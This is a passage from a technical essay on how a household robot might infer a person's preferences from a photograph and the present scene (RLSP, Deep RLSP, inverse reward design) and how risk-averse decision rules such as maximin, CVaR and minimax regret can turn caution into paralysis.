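The stated task therefore conflicts with the inferred reward, and the result depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the robot infers from the present kitchen a penalty of 1 for moving the mug off the counter and 2 for removing the newspaper. The task it infers from the photograph gives a reward of 4 for moving the mug and 1 for removing the newspaper. The robot does nothing if $\lambda$ is below 0.25, moves only the mug if $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 2, and clears the counter if $\lambda$ is above 2.

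The experiments give little guidance on choosing $\lambda$ in a real kitchen. Shah and colleagues tuned it separately for every method. In a later study of the same grid worlds, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues increased the weight of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had deliberately chosen stated rewards that lead to bad behaviour, but a household robot can't assume its instructions are wrong.

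Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior over Alice's preferences on the stated reward, which looks like a more principled way to combine the two. It performed about the same, and they point out that the conflict remains. Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change, so her task will predictably differ from what the present scene suggests she likes.

A more promising suggestion is to split the inferred reward into two parts. One would describe Alice's own task, such as walking to a particular door, and the other would describe the conditions she respected along the way, such as not breaking vases. The robot would combine only the second part with its own task. In the kitchen, the mug is on the counter because somebody was drinking coffee, which is no reason to keep it there now. Shah and colleagues didn't build this version, but they thought that comparing people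 with different tasks might reveal the conditions those people share.

### From grid worlds to learned models

Listing every possible history works only in tiny worlds. Lindner and colleagues sampled histories instead, by simulating time backwards from the observed state. In their algorithm, Deep RLSP, one network guesses the action that Alice has just taken and another guesses the state before it. Each update then has three steps:

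1. Simulate backwards from $s_0$ for $T$ steps and add up the features along the way.
2. From the state this leads to, simulate forwards with the behaviour that the current $\theta$ would produce, and add up the features again.
3. Change $\theta$ in proportion to the first total minus the second.

Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes broken vases. The forward simulations break the vase, but the backward ones end with an intact vase and so never contain a broken one. The third step therefore lowers the weight on broken vases.

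The features came from a network that had learned to compress states into short lists of numbers. Lindner and colleagues chose not to have a network learn the whole reward from one state, because it could adopt the most literal reading and give a reward of 1 to that state and 0 to every other state.

The experiments tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies. An agent trained on the true reward performed each task, and Deep RLSP received one state from that performance. For comparison, a simpler method ignored how that state came about and rewarded any state with similar features, much as a literal planner treats a goal image. The table gives average scores over three runs.

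| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Two-legged runner, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Two-legged runner, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

Resemblance did better than Deep RLSP on three of the four tasks. Unlike a photograph, each state in these tasks includes the speed of every joint, so a single state can show almost everything that running backwards involves. On the pendulum, resemblance failed completely, but Deep RLSP wasn't reliable either, since its standard error of 299 means that nearly all of its average came from one run.

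History mattered more when a preference was visible only in how the state came about. In the battery test, the resemblance method learned that batteries should not be used up, while Deep RLSP delivered a battery. Only Deep RLSP learned anything like balancing a runner on its front leg.

Deep RLSP would also be hard to apply to a kitchen robot because it relied on an accurate simulator for its forward runs. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting behaviour worked in the model but not in the actual environment. The backward model's errors also grew quickly, and histories of up to 30 steps gave worse results than histories of up to 10. Ten steps cover a fraction of a second for a running figure, while the history of a kitchen counter covers days.

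*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* also traces histories backwards, in small puzzles where a figure is heading for one of several goals. It uses 10 sampled histories per goal in a setting where an earlier method used over 300,000. The length of a history doesn't have to be fixed in advance, because a random draw after each backward step determines whether to continue. The method assumes that the snapshot could have been taken at any point on the figure's way to its goal, while RLSP treats the observed state as the end of what Alice did. The first assumption suits a half-read newspaper better, because its owner is probably still in the middle of something.

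### Care, effort and drift

The robot sees the kitchen as it is now, and an old photograph of the same kitchen can serve as the earlier state $s_{-T}$.

If the vase is intact in both the photograph and the present scene, nothing that happened in between broke it. Suppose someone who is careful with the vase has a 0.1% chance of breaking it on any given day, and someone who isn't has a 2% chance. A robot that starts out 50% sure the person is careful should become 53% sure if the photograph is a week old, and 85% sure if it is three months old. If the vase stood on top of a cupboard that nobody touches, the two chances would be about equal and the robot would learn nothing about whether the person is careful, as with the distant vase.

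Other features are evidence because someone made an effort to produce them. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have put there. The choice rule for moving the vase in a picture also applies here, and the arrangement is again worth 3 to people who want it and 0 to people who don't care. The table shows how many times more likely the arrangement is if the person wants it than if they don't care. The last column assumes that the arrangement also arises by itself half the time, regardless of what anyone wants.

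| Effort ($k$) | Arises only by hand | Also arises by itself half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 1.0 |

In the middle column, the evidence gets stronger as effort increases. In the last column, the values stay close to 1, and great effort weakens the evidence. This is because an arrangement that would be very hard to make on purpose, but often comes about by itself, almost certainly came about by itself.

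Spice jars in alphabetical order belong in the middle column. If the jars are in order in both pictures and somebody cooks with them, somebody has been putting them back in order, which is better evidence of a preference than either picture alone. The vase's position belongs in the last column. A vase moves a few centimetres whenever someone wipes the counter, so the robot has little reason to think anyone chose either position and no reason to spend time correcting it.

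### When the photograph and the counter disagree

If RLSP treats the photograph as the earlier state, it can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose the photograph was taken last week and shows the mug on the shelf, and today the mug is on the counter. RLSP would conclude that somebody moved the mug to the counter and probably likes it there, when the person handed over the photograph to have it put back on the shelf. Handing over the photograph settles what the person wants for the mug, because they did it after the mug was moved, and did it deliberately to get something changed. It is much weaker evidence about the newspaper, because the person may have picked the photograph for the mug and may have chosen to put the newspaper on the counter after the photograph was taken.

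So the robot has to weigh the two scenes separately for each object. The earlier calculation started with 10% of people wanting the newspaper gone, 60% not minding and 30% objecting, and didn't ask how it came to be on the counter. The table below adds that, for three versions of the present scene:

- The newspaper lies folded, as the delivery left it. This is equally likely whatever the person wants.
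- It is open at a half-finished crossword. The chance of finding it like this is 2% if the person wants it gone, 10% if they don't mind and 40% if they would object.
- It is a week old and under a dirty plate. The chances are 10%, 10% and 2%, because people seldom leave something they still want to read under a plate for a week.

The casual photograph has the earlier accident rate of 0.80. The person carefully staged the counter this morning for the other photograph, which has an accident rate of 0.05.

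| Newspaper now | Casual photo: wants it gone | Casual photo: would object | Staged photo: wants it gone | Staged photo: would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded, as delivered | 12% | 29% | 68% | 11% |
| Open at a crossword | 1% | 66% | 17% | 55% |
| A week old, under a plate | 15% | 8% | 74% | 2% |

When the photograph is casual, most of the evidence comes from the present scene. This evidence can't make it likely that the person wants removal, but it can move the chance that they object from 8% to 66%. When the photograph is staged, the counter was probably bare on purpose. Only the crossword is strong enough evidence to outweigh that, and even then the robot remains quite unsure. The most likely explanation is that the person cleared the newspaper away for the picture and put it back afterwards, but the calculation can't represent this because it treats the two scenes as independent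 once the person's wish is known.

The age of the evidence matters to the extent that the wish behind it can change. If a wish survives from the time of the photograph with probability $h$, and otherwise the robot has to start again from its prior $p$, then

$$P_{\text{now}} = h\,P_{\text{then}} + (1-h)\,p$$

People tend to keep mugs in the same place for years, so with $h = 0.9$, an old photograph that once justified 80% confidence about the mug still justifies 75%. An old photograph is weaker evidence about a newspaper, because today's paper is a different object from last week's. If the staged photograph in the first row is from last week and $h = 0.1$, the probability that the person wants today's paper gone drops from 68% to 16%.

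The closest experiments to this situation concern where to put things away. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in places such as a fridge or a pantry, six times each. They then tested whether programs could place the remaining objects in a half-filled fridge as its owner would. A program that used both the owner's earlier arrangements and the present contents put 59% of objects in the right place, compared with 44% for one that used a single earlier arrangement and 37% for one that used only the present contents. These scores don't isolate the effect of the information each program used, because the first two programs relied on a large language model and the third didn't. An older method that used both sources without a language model placed 23% correctly.

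Ramachandruni and Chernova's best program still had trouble when the shelves were already crowded. It relied too much on its summary of the earlier arrangements and sometimes grouped objects that didn't belong together. It was also sensitive to stray placements, such as a coffee mug once left in the fridge. An accident rate is meant to discount these. They suggest filtering the earlier evidence first and letting a separate model, trained on present scenes, resolve any conflicts. But their tests can't show how well a program would handle the newspaper, because they made each half-filled scene by removing objects from the owner's finished arrangement. The objects that remained were therefore always in the right place.

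### Neglect, constraint and other people

All of this assumes that the person had the time, the means and the sole right to arrange the kitchen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The room doesn't show how tidy he wants it, and a robot that treated the mess as his choice might work to preserve it.

A neglected room is better evidence that someone took care not to damage things than that they wanted things where they are. If Bob has had a busy week, that explains why his dishes have piled up, since this happens when nobody does anything. It doesn't explain why a vase next to the sink he uses every day is still intact, because even a busy person has to avoid knocking it over.

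A constraint can also look like a preference. In the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, the choice set for a present scene contains every possible state of the world. But a tenant who isn't allowed to drill into the wall couldn't have added a second shelf, so their crowded counter doesn't show that they like it crowded. Lindner and colleagues simulate the past because, they say, a robot has to separate what a person couldn't control from what they designed on purpose, but the simulation can do this only if it includes the landlord's rules.

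The person may also not yet know how they want the kitchen. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning to get it. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their observer watches the learner act over time, but a robot that sees only the kitchen of someone who moved in last week has much less evidence.

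In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply the idea of Shah and colleagues on a much larger scale. They argue that the world without a new AI agent tends to suit people, because people have improved it, will continue to improve it, and evolved to live in it. They accept that the reverse is possible but call such cases contrived. That may be fair for a civilisation, but it is ordinary for one kitchen to be in a state that nobody likes on a given morning. Their point that people will continue to improve things does apply to the newspaper, because somebody will probably deal with it if the robot leaves it where it is.

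The scene in a shared kitchen reflects several people's wishes. RLSP and Deep RLSP both assume that a single person shaped the scene, and Lindner and colleagues expect that a realistic setting will need new algorithms. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes people's reasons for placing objects in terms that people can read and robots can weight differently for each user, partly because shared homes require it. If the crossword belongs to a flatmate, it is weak evidence about whether the person with the photograph wants a bare counter, but still good evidence that somebody would object to losing it. The robot would then have to decide whose wishes count, which it cannot learn from either scene.

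## Acting on uncertain intentions: when caution becomes paralysis

Even if it is clear whose wishes count, the robot needs both the posterior and a decision rule, which is a method for turning probabilities and stakes into a choice. The posterior gives an 80% chance that the person wants the mug on the shelf and a 12% chance that they want the newspaper gone. Two robots with these same beliefs but different decision rules might act differently. One might move the mug because of the 80%, while the other might leave it because of the remaining 20%.

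To compare the rules, suppose making a wanted change scores 1 and leaving things alone scores 0. Moving the mug when the person didn't mean to ask for that scores −0.5, because they have to fetch it. Discarding the newspaper when they didn't mean to ask for that scores −5, because they can't get it back. These scores are invented, like the probabilities.

### Four decision rules

Let $w$ be a possible wish, $P(w)$ its posterior probability, and $V_w(\xi)$ the value of plan $\xi$ to a person with that wish. The most familiar rule picks the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average over all the wishes:

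$$\max_\xi \sum_w P(w)\, V_w(\xi)$$

Moving the mug has an expected value of $0.80 \times 1 - 0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, so the robot moves it. Discarding the newspaper has an expected value of about −4.3, so the robot leaves it.

Worst-case planning, which economists call maximin, ignores the probabilities and judges each plan by the least favourable wish that is still possible:

$$\max_\xi \min_w V_w(\xi)$$

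The robot does nothing, because doing nothing is worth 0 whatever the person wants, while moving the mug could be worth −0.5 and discarding the newspaper could be worth −5.

A third rule lies between these two. It averages over only the worst fraction $q$ of the outcomes, for example the worst 10%. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, and the robot maximises

$$\max_\xi \max_\sigma \left\{ \sigma - \frac{1}{q} \sum_w P(w)\, \max\!\left(0,\, \sigma - V_w(\xi)\right) \right\}$$

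where the best $\sigma$ is the cut-off between the worst fraction and the rest. At $q = 1$ this is the expected value, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. For the mug, once $q$ exceeds 0.20, the formula gives $1 - 0.30/q$. The robot therefore moves the mug only if it averages over more than about the worst 30% of outcomes. No value of $q$ makes it discard the newspaper.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply this rule to a posterior over rewards. They count the fraction from the other end, so their 0.95 means the worst 5%. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) uses the same convention as this section, with 1 meaning no special concern for bad outcomes.

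The last rule, minimax regret, looks at each plan's regret, here how far it falls short of the best plan for the same wish. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the rule for possible worlds that may differ in their rewards. The robot picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\xi \max_w \left[ \max_{\xi'} V_w(\xi') - V_w(\xi) \right]$$

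Leaving the mug when the person wanted it moved has a regret of 1, and moving it when they didn't want that has a regret of 0.5, so the robot moves it. For the newspaper, the regret is 1 for wrongly leaving it and 5 for wrongly discarding it, so the robot leaves it.

| Decision rule | Mug | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Moves it | Leaves it |
| Worst case | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Average of the worst 10% | Leaves it | Leaves it |
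| Average of the worst 50% | Moves it | Leaves it |
| Minimax regret | Moves it | Leaves it |

In this example, the robot is being cautious if it moves the mug, because that change is well supported, and leaves the newspaper alone, because that change is doubtful and a mistake would be serious. Leaving the mug as well would be paralysis, because moving it is worthwhile given the robot's own probabilities and stakes.

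The expected-value choices don't depend much on the exact stakes. The robot would still move the mug if the penalty for an unintended move were nearly 4 instead of 0.5, and it would leave the newspaper as long as the penalty for discarding it by mistake were more than about 0.13. Applying the penalty of 5 only when the person would object (a 29% probability) raises the expected value of discarding the newspaper to about −1.4, so the robot still leaves it.

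The vase is a closer call. The person probably doesn't want it moved, but if the harm from a pointless 10 cm shift were less than about 0.17, the 14% chance that they do would be enough to favour moving it, ignoring side effects. A 1% chance of dropping a vase worth 20 adds an expected loss of 0.2, which is enough reason to leave it alone.

### Planning with the average reward

In inverse reward design, a wish is a list of weights and the value of a plan is a weighted sum of its features, $V_w(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The average over wishes then simplifies:

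$$\sum_w P(w)\, w^\top \phi(\xi) = \Big(\sum_w P(w)\, w\Big)^{\!\top} \phi(\xi) = \bar w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Maximising expected value is therefore the same as planning with one reward, the average $\bar w$. A robot that is certain the person values the newspaper's removal at −4.3 acts exactly like one that is unsure whether the value is +1 or −5 but has an average estimate of −4.3, as long as neither learns more before it acts.

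Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as a reason to plan differently, because it discards the uncertainty their method was built to produce. That objection seems too strong in the newspaper example, where the average of −4.3 already reflects both the uncertainty and the stakes, and leads to the right decision.

It is more convincing for lava, where the evidence leaves the prior unchanged. If unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to be good or bad under the prior, the average weight on lava is zero, and the robot drives through whenever that is shorter. If the prior includes a 10% chance that the terrain would destroy the robot, with a weight of −100, the average is −10 and the robot will take a long detour. Maximizing expected value can make the robot very cautious, but only if somebody has included the possibility of a large loss in the prior.

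### The worst-case planner in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a set of sample weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and planned for the least favourable ones. They tried two versions. One finds the single list of weights that is worst for the whole route, and the other finds the worst weights separately at each step:

$$\max_\xi \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi) \qquad\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

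Assuming the worst wish at each step is more pessimistic than judging the whole job under one wish at a time, because it can combine wishes that contradict each other. Suppose a robot could move a mug from the counter to the shelf, but doesn't know whether the person cares mainly about clearing the counter or mainly about filling the shelf. If they care mainly about the counter, taking the mug off it is worth 2 and putting the mug on the shelf is worth −1. If they care mainly about the shelf, the values are reversed. The whole job is worth 1 either way, so a robot that considers one wish at a time moves the mug. A robot that assumes the worst wish at each step values both steps at −1 and leaves the mug where it is.

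In Lavaland, however, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they had only a limited set of samples. Taking the minimum at each step needs one sample that assigns a low value to lava and another that assigns a low value to some other terrain, whereas judging the whole route needs a single sample with the worst value for every terrain at once.

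Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, reached a different conclusion about plans for medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater gliders. They plan against an imagined adversary that picks the worst version of the world. When the uncertainties are linked, letting the adversary switch versions at every step gives it too much power and may make the plans too conservative. Making it keep the same version for several steps improved their results considerably. The two findings are compatible, since extra pessimism can make up for a poor sample of wishes but is a hindrance once the samples are good.

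When a robot plans for the worst case among sampled wishes, drawing more samples makes it less likely to act, even though its beliefs stay the same. Suppose the kitchen robot moves the mug only if every wish it draws from its posterior includes moving it. The chance of that is about 11% with 10 draws and about 1% with 20.

One remedy is to limit which preferences a robot treats as possible. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying coffee for someone who has pushed the arm away from a laptop. The robot is now confident that it should avoid the laptop but unsure whether it may cross a nearby table. The paper's worst-case planner considers only the robot's best estimate of the person's preferences and alternatives one standard deviation from that estimate.

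When the robot had little uncertainty, this planner took almost the same path as one that used only the best estimate. When the robot was unsure about the table, it kept away, even though the person might have wanted it to cross. Narrowing the set of possible wishes in this way reduces paralysis, but it can also exclude an unlikely wish under which the plan would be disastrous.

Worst-case planning also does not distinguish dangerous surprises from welcome ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. If the designer considered neither, the posterior leaves the value of both uncertain, and the worst plausible value for gold can be as low as that for lava.

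### What counts as zero

Worst-case planning also depends on the reference point, the outcome that gets the value zero under every wish. The reference point doesn't affect how plans rank by expected value, because adding the same amount to every plan's value under a given wish changes all the averages equally.

For a worst-case planner, the order of actions can change completely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions. If the second is always scored as zero, the robot takes it unless the first is better under every wish in the posterior. They point out that the zero point is usually arbitrary, so it shouldn't decide what the robot does.

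Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points. The first gives the starting state the value zero. A robot that can stay there is then guaranteed zero, and anything else it does will score below zero if it is worse than staying put under even one sampled wish. The robot therefore tends to stay put when the posterior leaves the values very uncertain. They consider this desirable, and it would be if staying put were always acceptable, but in the kitchen it means the robot never moves the mug.

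The second reference point is the training feature counts, meaning the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward produced in the training environment. The third is a measure of how much reward is available in total under each wish:

$$c_i = \log \int \exp\!\left(w_i^\top \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi$$

Subtracting $c_i$ favours plans that do well compared with the alternatives under every wish. The integral weights the best routes most, so subtracting $c_i$ works much like regret, which subtracts the value of the single best plan.

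Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a comparison before their main experiment and found that training feature counts worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps. The robot could usually find a route much like the ones from training. Such a route scored close to zero whatever the person wanted, while a route across lava could score far lower. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

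The kitchen example shows how much the planner's choice can depend on the reference point. The arrangement in the photograph corresponds to the training behaviour. If that arrangement counts as zero, leaving the newspaper scores −1 under the wish to have it gone, while removing it scores 0 under every wish, so the worst-case planner removes it. The table applies the same stakes to each reference point.

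| What counts as zero | Mug | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| The present scene | Stays | Stays |
| The photograph | Moves | Goes |
| The total reward available under each wish | Moves | Stays |
| The best plan for each wish | Moves | Stays |

The same pessimistic planner can do nothing or copy the photograph as faithfully as a literal planner, depending only on which reference point is scored as zero. When it copies the photograph, it does so because the person might want every change in it, however unlikely that is. The reference point that did best in Lavaland does worst here because the training routes contained no lava, whereas the photograph contains the changes that are in doubt.

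Brown and colleagues found a similar effect with demonstrations. Their robot saw someone cross only white squares and had to choose a route from a corner where the demonstrator had never been. When the planner maximised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, it took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might be bad too and the longer route crossed more of them. When it measured each outcome against the demonstrator's performance, it avoided red squares.

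*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that a robot using this second reference point doesn't have to imitate everything. It stays close to the demonstration where it is unsure and departs from it where the posterior gives high confidence that something else is better. A kitchen robot that averaged over a moderate fraction of outcomes could treat the photograph similarly. However, it would still follow the picture by default, when it should need a good reason to do so for the newspaper.

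### Regret as a less timid rule

Economists have studied the same kind of paralysis in policy choice. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well the present policy works but can only put limits on how well a proposed one would work. The lower limit is always below the known value, so a planner who uses maximin, choosing the policy with the best worst case, keeps the present policy whatever the evidence shows.

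*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) gives an example from investment. If the possible returns range from losses to gains, a planner following the worst-case rule never invests, even when a gain is more likely. A planner that minimises worst-case regret is less conservative, but it relied too heavily on the first returns it saw and failed to adapt when conditions changed. This would also be a weakness in a household where people change their minds.

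As Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, maximin ranks choices only by their worst possible outcomes, whereas regret measures how much worse a choice's outcome is than the best one achievable in the same circumstances. If the person wants the mug moved, failing to move it counts as a mistake under regret but not under maximin.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) provides the best evidence on how maximin and minimax regret perform with uncertain rewards. The program starts with only an upper and a lower limit for each reward. It narrows these limits by asking a user whether a reward is at least some amount, and computes a new policy after each answer. Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules' policies on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each.

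They had generated the true rewards themselves, so they could measure how much each policy actually lost. The regret policies lost far less than the maximin policies. After the first few questions, the best regret-based procedure even did better on worst-case value, which maximin is meant to maximise, because it asked more useful questions. In a second problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, its questions covered about 12% of the possible rewards, compared with about 68% for the corresponding maximin procedure.

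Part of minimax regret's advantage therefore comes from what the program learned by using it, which wouldn't help a robot that has to act on one photograph. Minimax regret also takes much longer to compute, because the program has to find the best policy for each possible reward as well as its own policy. Still, these results show that a robot can avoid serious mistakes without planning for the worst outcome.

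Minimax regret has a different weakness. *Using Ordinal Voting* shows that, in a choice between a known policy and an uncertain one, minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value would if the planner valued the uncertain policy at the midpoint between its limits. In the kitchen, this means treating every change as having a 50% chance of being wanted. The midpoint is +0.25 for the mug and −2 for the newspaper, so both decisions are right.

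But suppose that switching on the lamp has a value of −0.5 if the person doesn't want it lit. The halfway value is again +0.25, so the robot switches it on, even though there is only a 1% chance that the person wants this and the expected value is about −0.5. A robot using this rule can't be paralysed by small risks, but it ignores most of the information in the photograph and the prior.

Minimax regret can also lead to a gamble. Manski shows that a planner who can give different people different treatments should divide the population to limit both possible errors. With the kitchen's stakes, his formula would move the mug in two-thirds of identical kitchens and discard the newspaper in one-sixth. A company with robots in thousands of homes could follow that advice, but a single robot would have to decide at random whether to throw the newspaper away. Here the robot has usable probabilities,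 and based on them, throwing the newspaper away loses about 4.3 on average.

Manski presents maximin and minimax regret as rules for people who don't find it credible to assign probabilities. That is the best argument for using them with a goal image, because accident rates may be little more than guesses. But the decision about the mug doesn't require a precise rate. Maximizing expected value favors moving it whenever the probability that the person wants it moved is above one-third, and that probability is 45% even with an accident rate of 0.50.

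### How detail leads to paralysis

Kitchens have many more features than a mug and a newspaper, and a robot that notices more of them has more reasons to hesitate. Suppose a plan for shelving the mug touches 14 features, such as the position of a neighbouring bowl, the direction the mug's handle faces and the space left on the shelf. If each result is independently acceptable with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are acceptable is

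$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

If a plan affects 14 features and the robot is 95% sure about each, it will more likely than not get at least one wrong. If the robot acts only when it is at least 90% sure that everything is acceptable, it can affect no more than two such features. To affect all 14, it would have to be more than 99% sure about each.

Whether this should stop the robot depends on how bad the mistakes are. Suppose the finished job is worth 1 and each unacceptable detail subtracts 0.5. On average 0.7 details will be wrong, so the plan's expected value is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, and the robot should go ahead. A robot that instead used the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, about −0.35, would not act. A worst-case planner would score the plan at −6, its value if all 14 details are wrong, though the chance of that is less than one in a billion billion.

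The probability that everything is acceptable also depends heavily on the assumption that the details are independent. It is 0.95 if the details are all acceptable or all unacceptable together, and 0.30 if no two of them are ever wrong at once. Details of one object are often acceptable or unacceptable together, since someone who doesn't mind the mug being on the shelf is unlikely to mind each part of its new position separately. A robot that splits the mug into ten features and treats them as unrelated will therefore become more hesitant without having learned of any new risk.

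Adding more changes can make a cautious robot more willing to act. Suppose there are two mugs, each with an 80% chance of being wanted on the shelf and the same stakes as before. If the two wishes are independent, the chance that the robot is wrong about both is only 4%. A robot that averages over the worst 20% of outcomes would leave a single mug on the counter but would put away both mugs, because the gain from one usually covers the loss from the other. The 14 features don't have this effect because each adds a way to fail but no further benefit. A second mug wouldn't help either if the person always wants both moved or neither.

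The robot's decision also depends on whether it can separate the changes. If it judges all four changes in the photograph together, it rejects them all, because the likely loss from discarding the newspaper outweighs the gain from moving the mug. If it can consider them one by one, it can move the mug without discarding the newspaper. The same applies to details of the plan. For example, moving the mug by a route that avoids the bowl removes one of the 14 features.

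### When doing nothing is safe

There are good reasons for a robot to do nothing when it is unsure what someone wants. If it leaves a newspaper on the counter, the owner can throw it away in a few seconds, but an owner who was still doing the crossword can't finish it once the newspaper is gone. Leaving the newspaper also keeps both options open until the robot knows more. And a new owner may reasonably prefer a robot that leaves a few jobs undone to one that occasionally throws away something important.

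This argument has less force when a mistake would do little harm. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that encounters an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuuming robot that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes. The robot has much less need for caution, and it would clean badly if it avoided every patch of red flooring in case it was lava. Even for a car, too much caution about unlikely events can produce absurd behaviour, such as never joining a busy motorway.

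To let designers choose how much caution a task needs, Brown and colleagues combine two of the rules, giving weight $b$ to expected value and $1-b$ to the average of the worst outcomes. If the kitchen robot uses the worst 5%, it moves the mug when

$$0.70\,b - 0.5\,(1-b) > 0$$

which means any $b$ above about 0.42. It leaves the newspaper at every setting, because both parts are negative. A designer could therefore choose a fairly cautious setting without making the robot useless, at least with these stakes.

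In the cases so far, nothing gets worse while the robot waits. Suppose the fridge door is open and the photograph shows it closed. There is an 80% chance that the person wants it closed and a 20% chance that they are still unloading their shopping. Closing the door is worth 1 if they want it closed and −0.5 if they don't. If they want it closed and the robot leaves it open, the food spoils, which is worth −3. The worst result of closing the door is −0.5 and the worst result of waiting is −3, so even a worst-case planner closes it.

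Brown and colleagues tested a case of this kind in a simulated factory, where a program had to decide whether to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacement was expensive. Doing nothing usually cost little, but the chance of a very large cost grew as the machine aged. The planner that maximised expected value never replaced anything. The more cautious planner, which considered only the worst 1% of outcomes, sometimes replaced parts in the middle stages of wear and always did so in the last.

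The same thing can happen at the scale of climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose a policy that performs acceptably under many different models, and that policy cuts emissions faster. A planner that treated the present climate as a safe starting point would miss this, because the climate won't stay as it is if nobody acts.

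Suppose the robot could make a single change. Let $p$ be the probability that the person wants it, $G$ the gain from making it if they do, $L$ the loss from making it if they don't, and $D$ the damage from waiting if they want it.

| Decision rule | The robot makes the change when |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $p\,(G + D) > (1-p)\,L$ |
| Worst case, with an undamaged present scene as zero | $D > L$ |
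| Average of the worst fraction $q$, if waiting does no damage | $q > (1-p)\,(G+L)/G$ |
| Minimax regret | $G + D > L$ |

The worst-case condition doesn't include the gain $G$. If waiting does no damage, a worst-case planner won't make any change that might be unwelcome, however likely the person is to want it and however much they would gain, so it leaves the mug on the counter. It closes the fridge door because the damage from leaving it open (3) is greater than the harm of closing it when the person wanted it open (0.5).

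Whether an outcome counts as a missed gain or as damage can depend on how it is described. A mug left on the counter could be described as a missed gain of 1, or as a loss of 1 compared with the kitchen the person asked for. Expected value gives the same answer for both descriptions, but the worst-case planner leaves the mug where it is if it counts as a missed gain and moves it if it counts as a loss.

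A robot is most likely to be paralysed if it assumes that leaving the scene alone is safe, gives an improbable objection as much weight as a probable one, and needs every detail of a plan to be acceptable before it starts. Sensible caution is more likely if the robot can judge each change separately, roughly estimate how likely the person is to object and how much is at stake, and account for what happens while it waits.

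The hardest cases are those where both acting and waiting can do permanent harm. If a pan of milk is about to boil over onto a newspaper, the newspaper may be ruined if the robot waits. But switching off the hob could ruin the meal if the person is about to return to a recipe that needs the heat. Every decision rule then depends on how the robot compares these two harms, which the photograph can't show.

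## Asking, and other ways to reduce the uncertainty

When a photograph doesn't show how much someone would mind losing a newspaper, the robot can ask them. Asking lets even a very cautious robot continue its work, but each question takes the person's time. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out which questions to ask when a robot knows its task but doesn't know which side effects the person will accept.

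They describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. A feature is free if the robot knows it may change the feature, locked if the robot knows it must not, and unknown otherwise. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the person permits a change, however likely the person is to agree. In the kitchen, the robot would leave the mug on the counter, as it would under worst-case planning, but it could move the mug after a single "yes" from the person.

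### Finding the features worth asking about

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. The robot can instead go through an open door and then open a second door. On this route, it can push aside either of two boxes, which may hold something fragile, or take longer to go round them. There is also a third box and a third door.

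The robot could ask about every unknown feature, but Zhang and colleagues reject this as unbearably tedious for the person. Their algorithm first finds the features that could matter:

1. Assume that every unknown feature is free, and find the best plan. It crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. Lock the carpet and plan again. The best plan now moves the first box and opens the second door, so these are relevant too.
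3. Lock other combinations of the relevant features, plan again each time, and add any new features that the plans change. Stop when no new ones turn up.

The third box and the third door aren't relevant, because no set of answers would lead the robot to change them. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the algorithm can skip 11. For instance, if the best plan with the carpet locked doesn't touch the second box, locking that box too won't change the plan.

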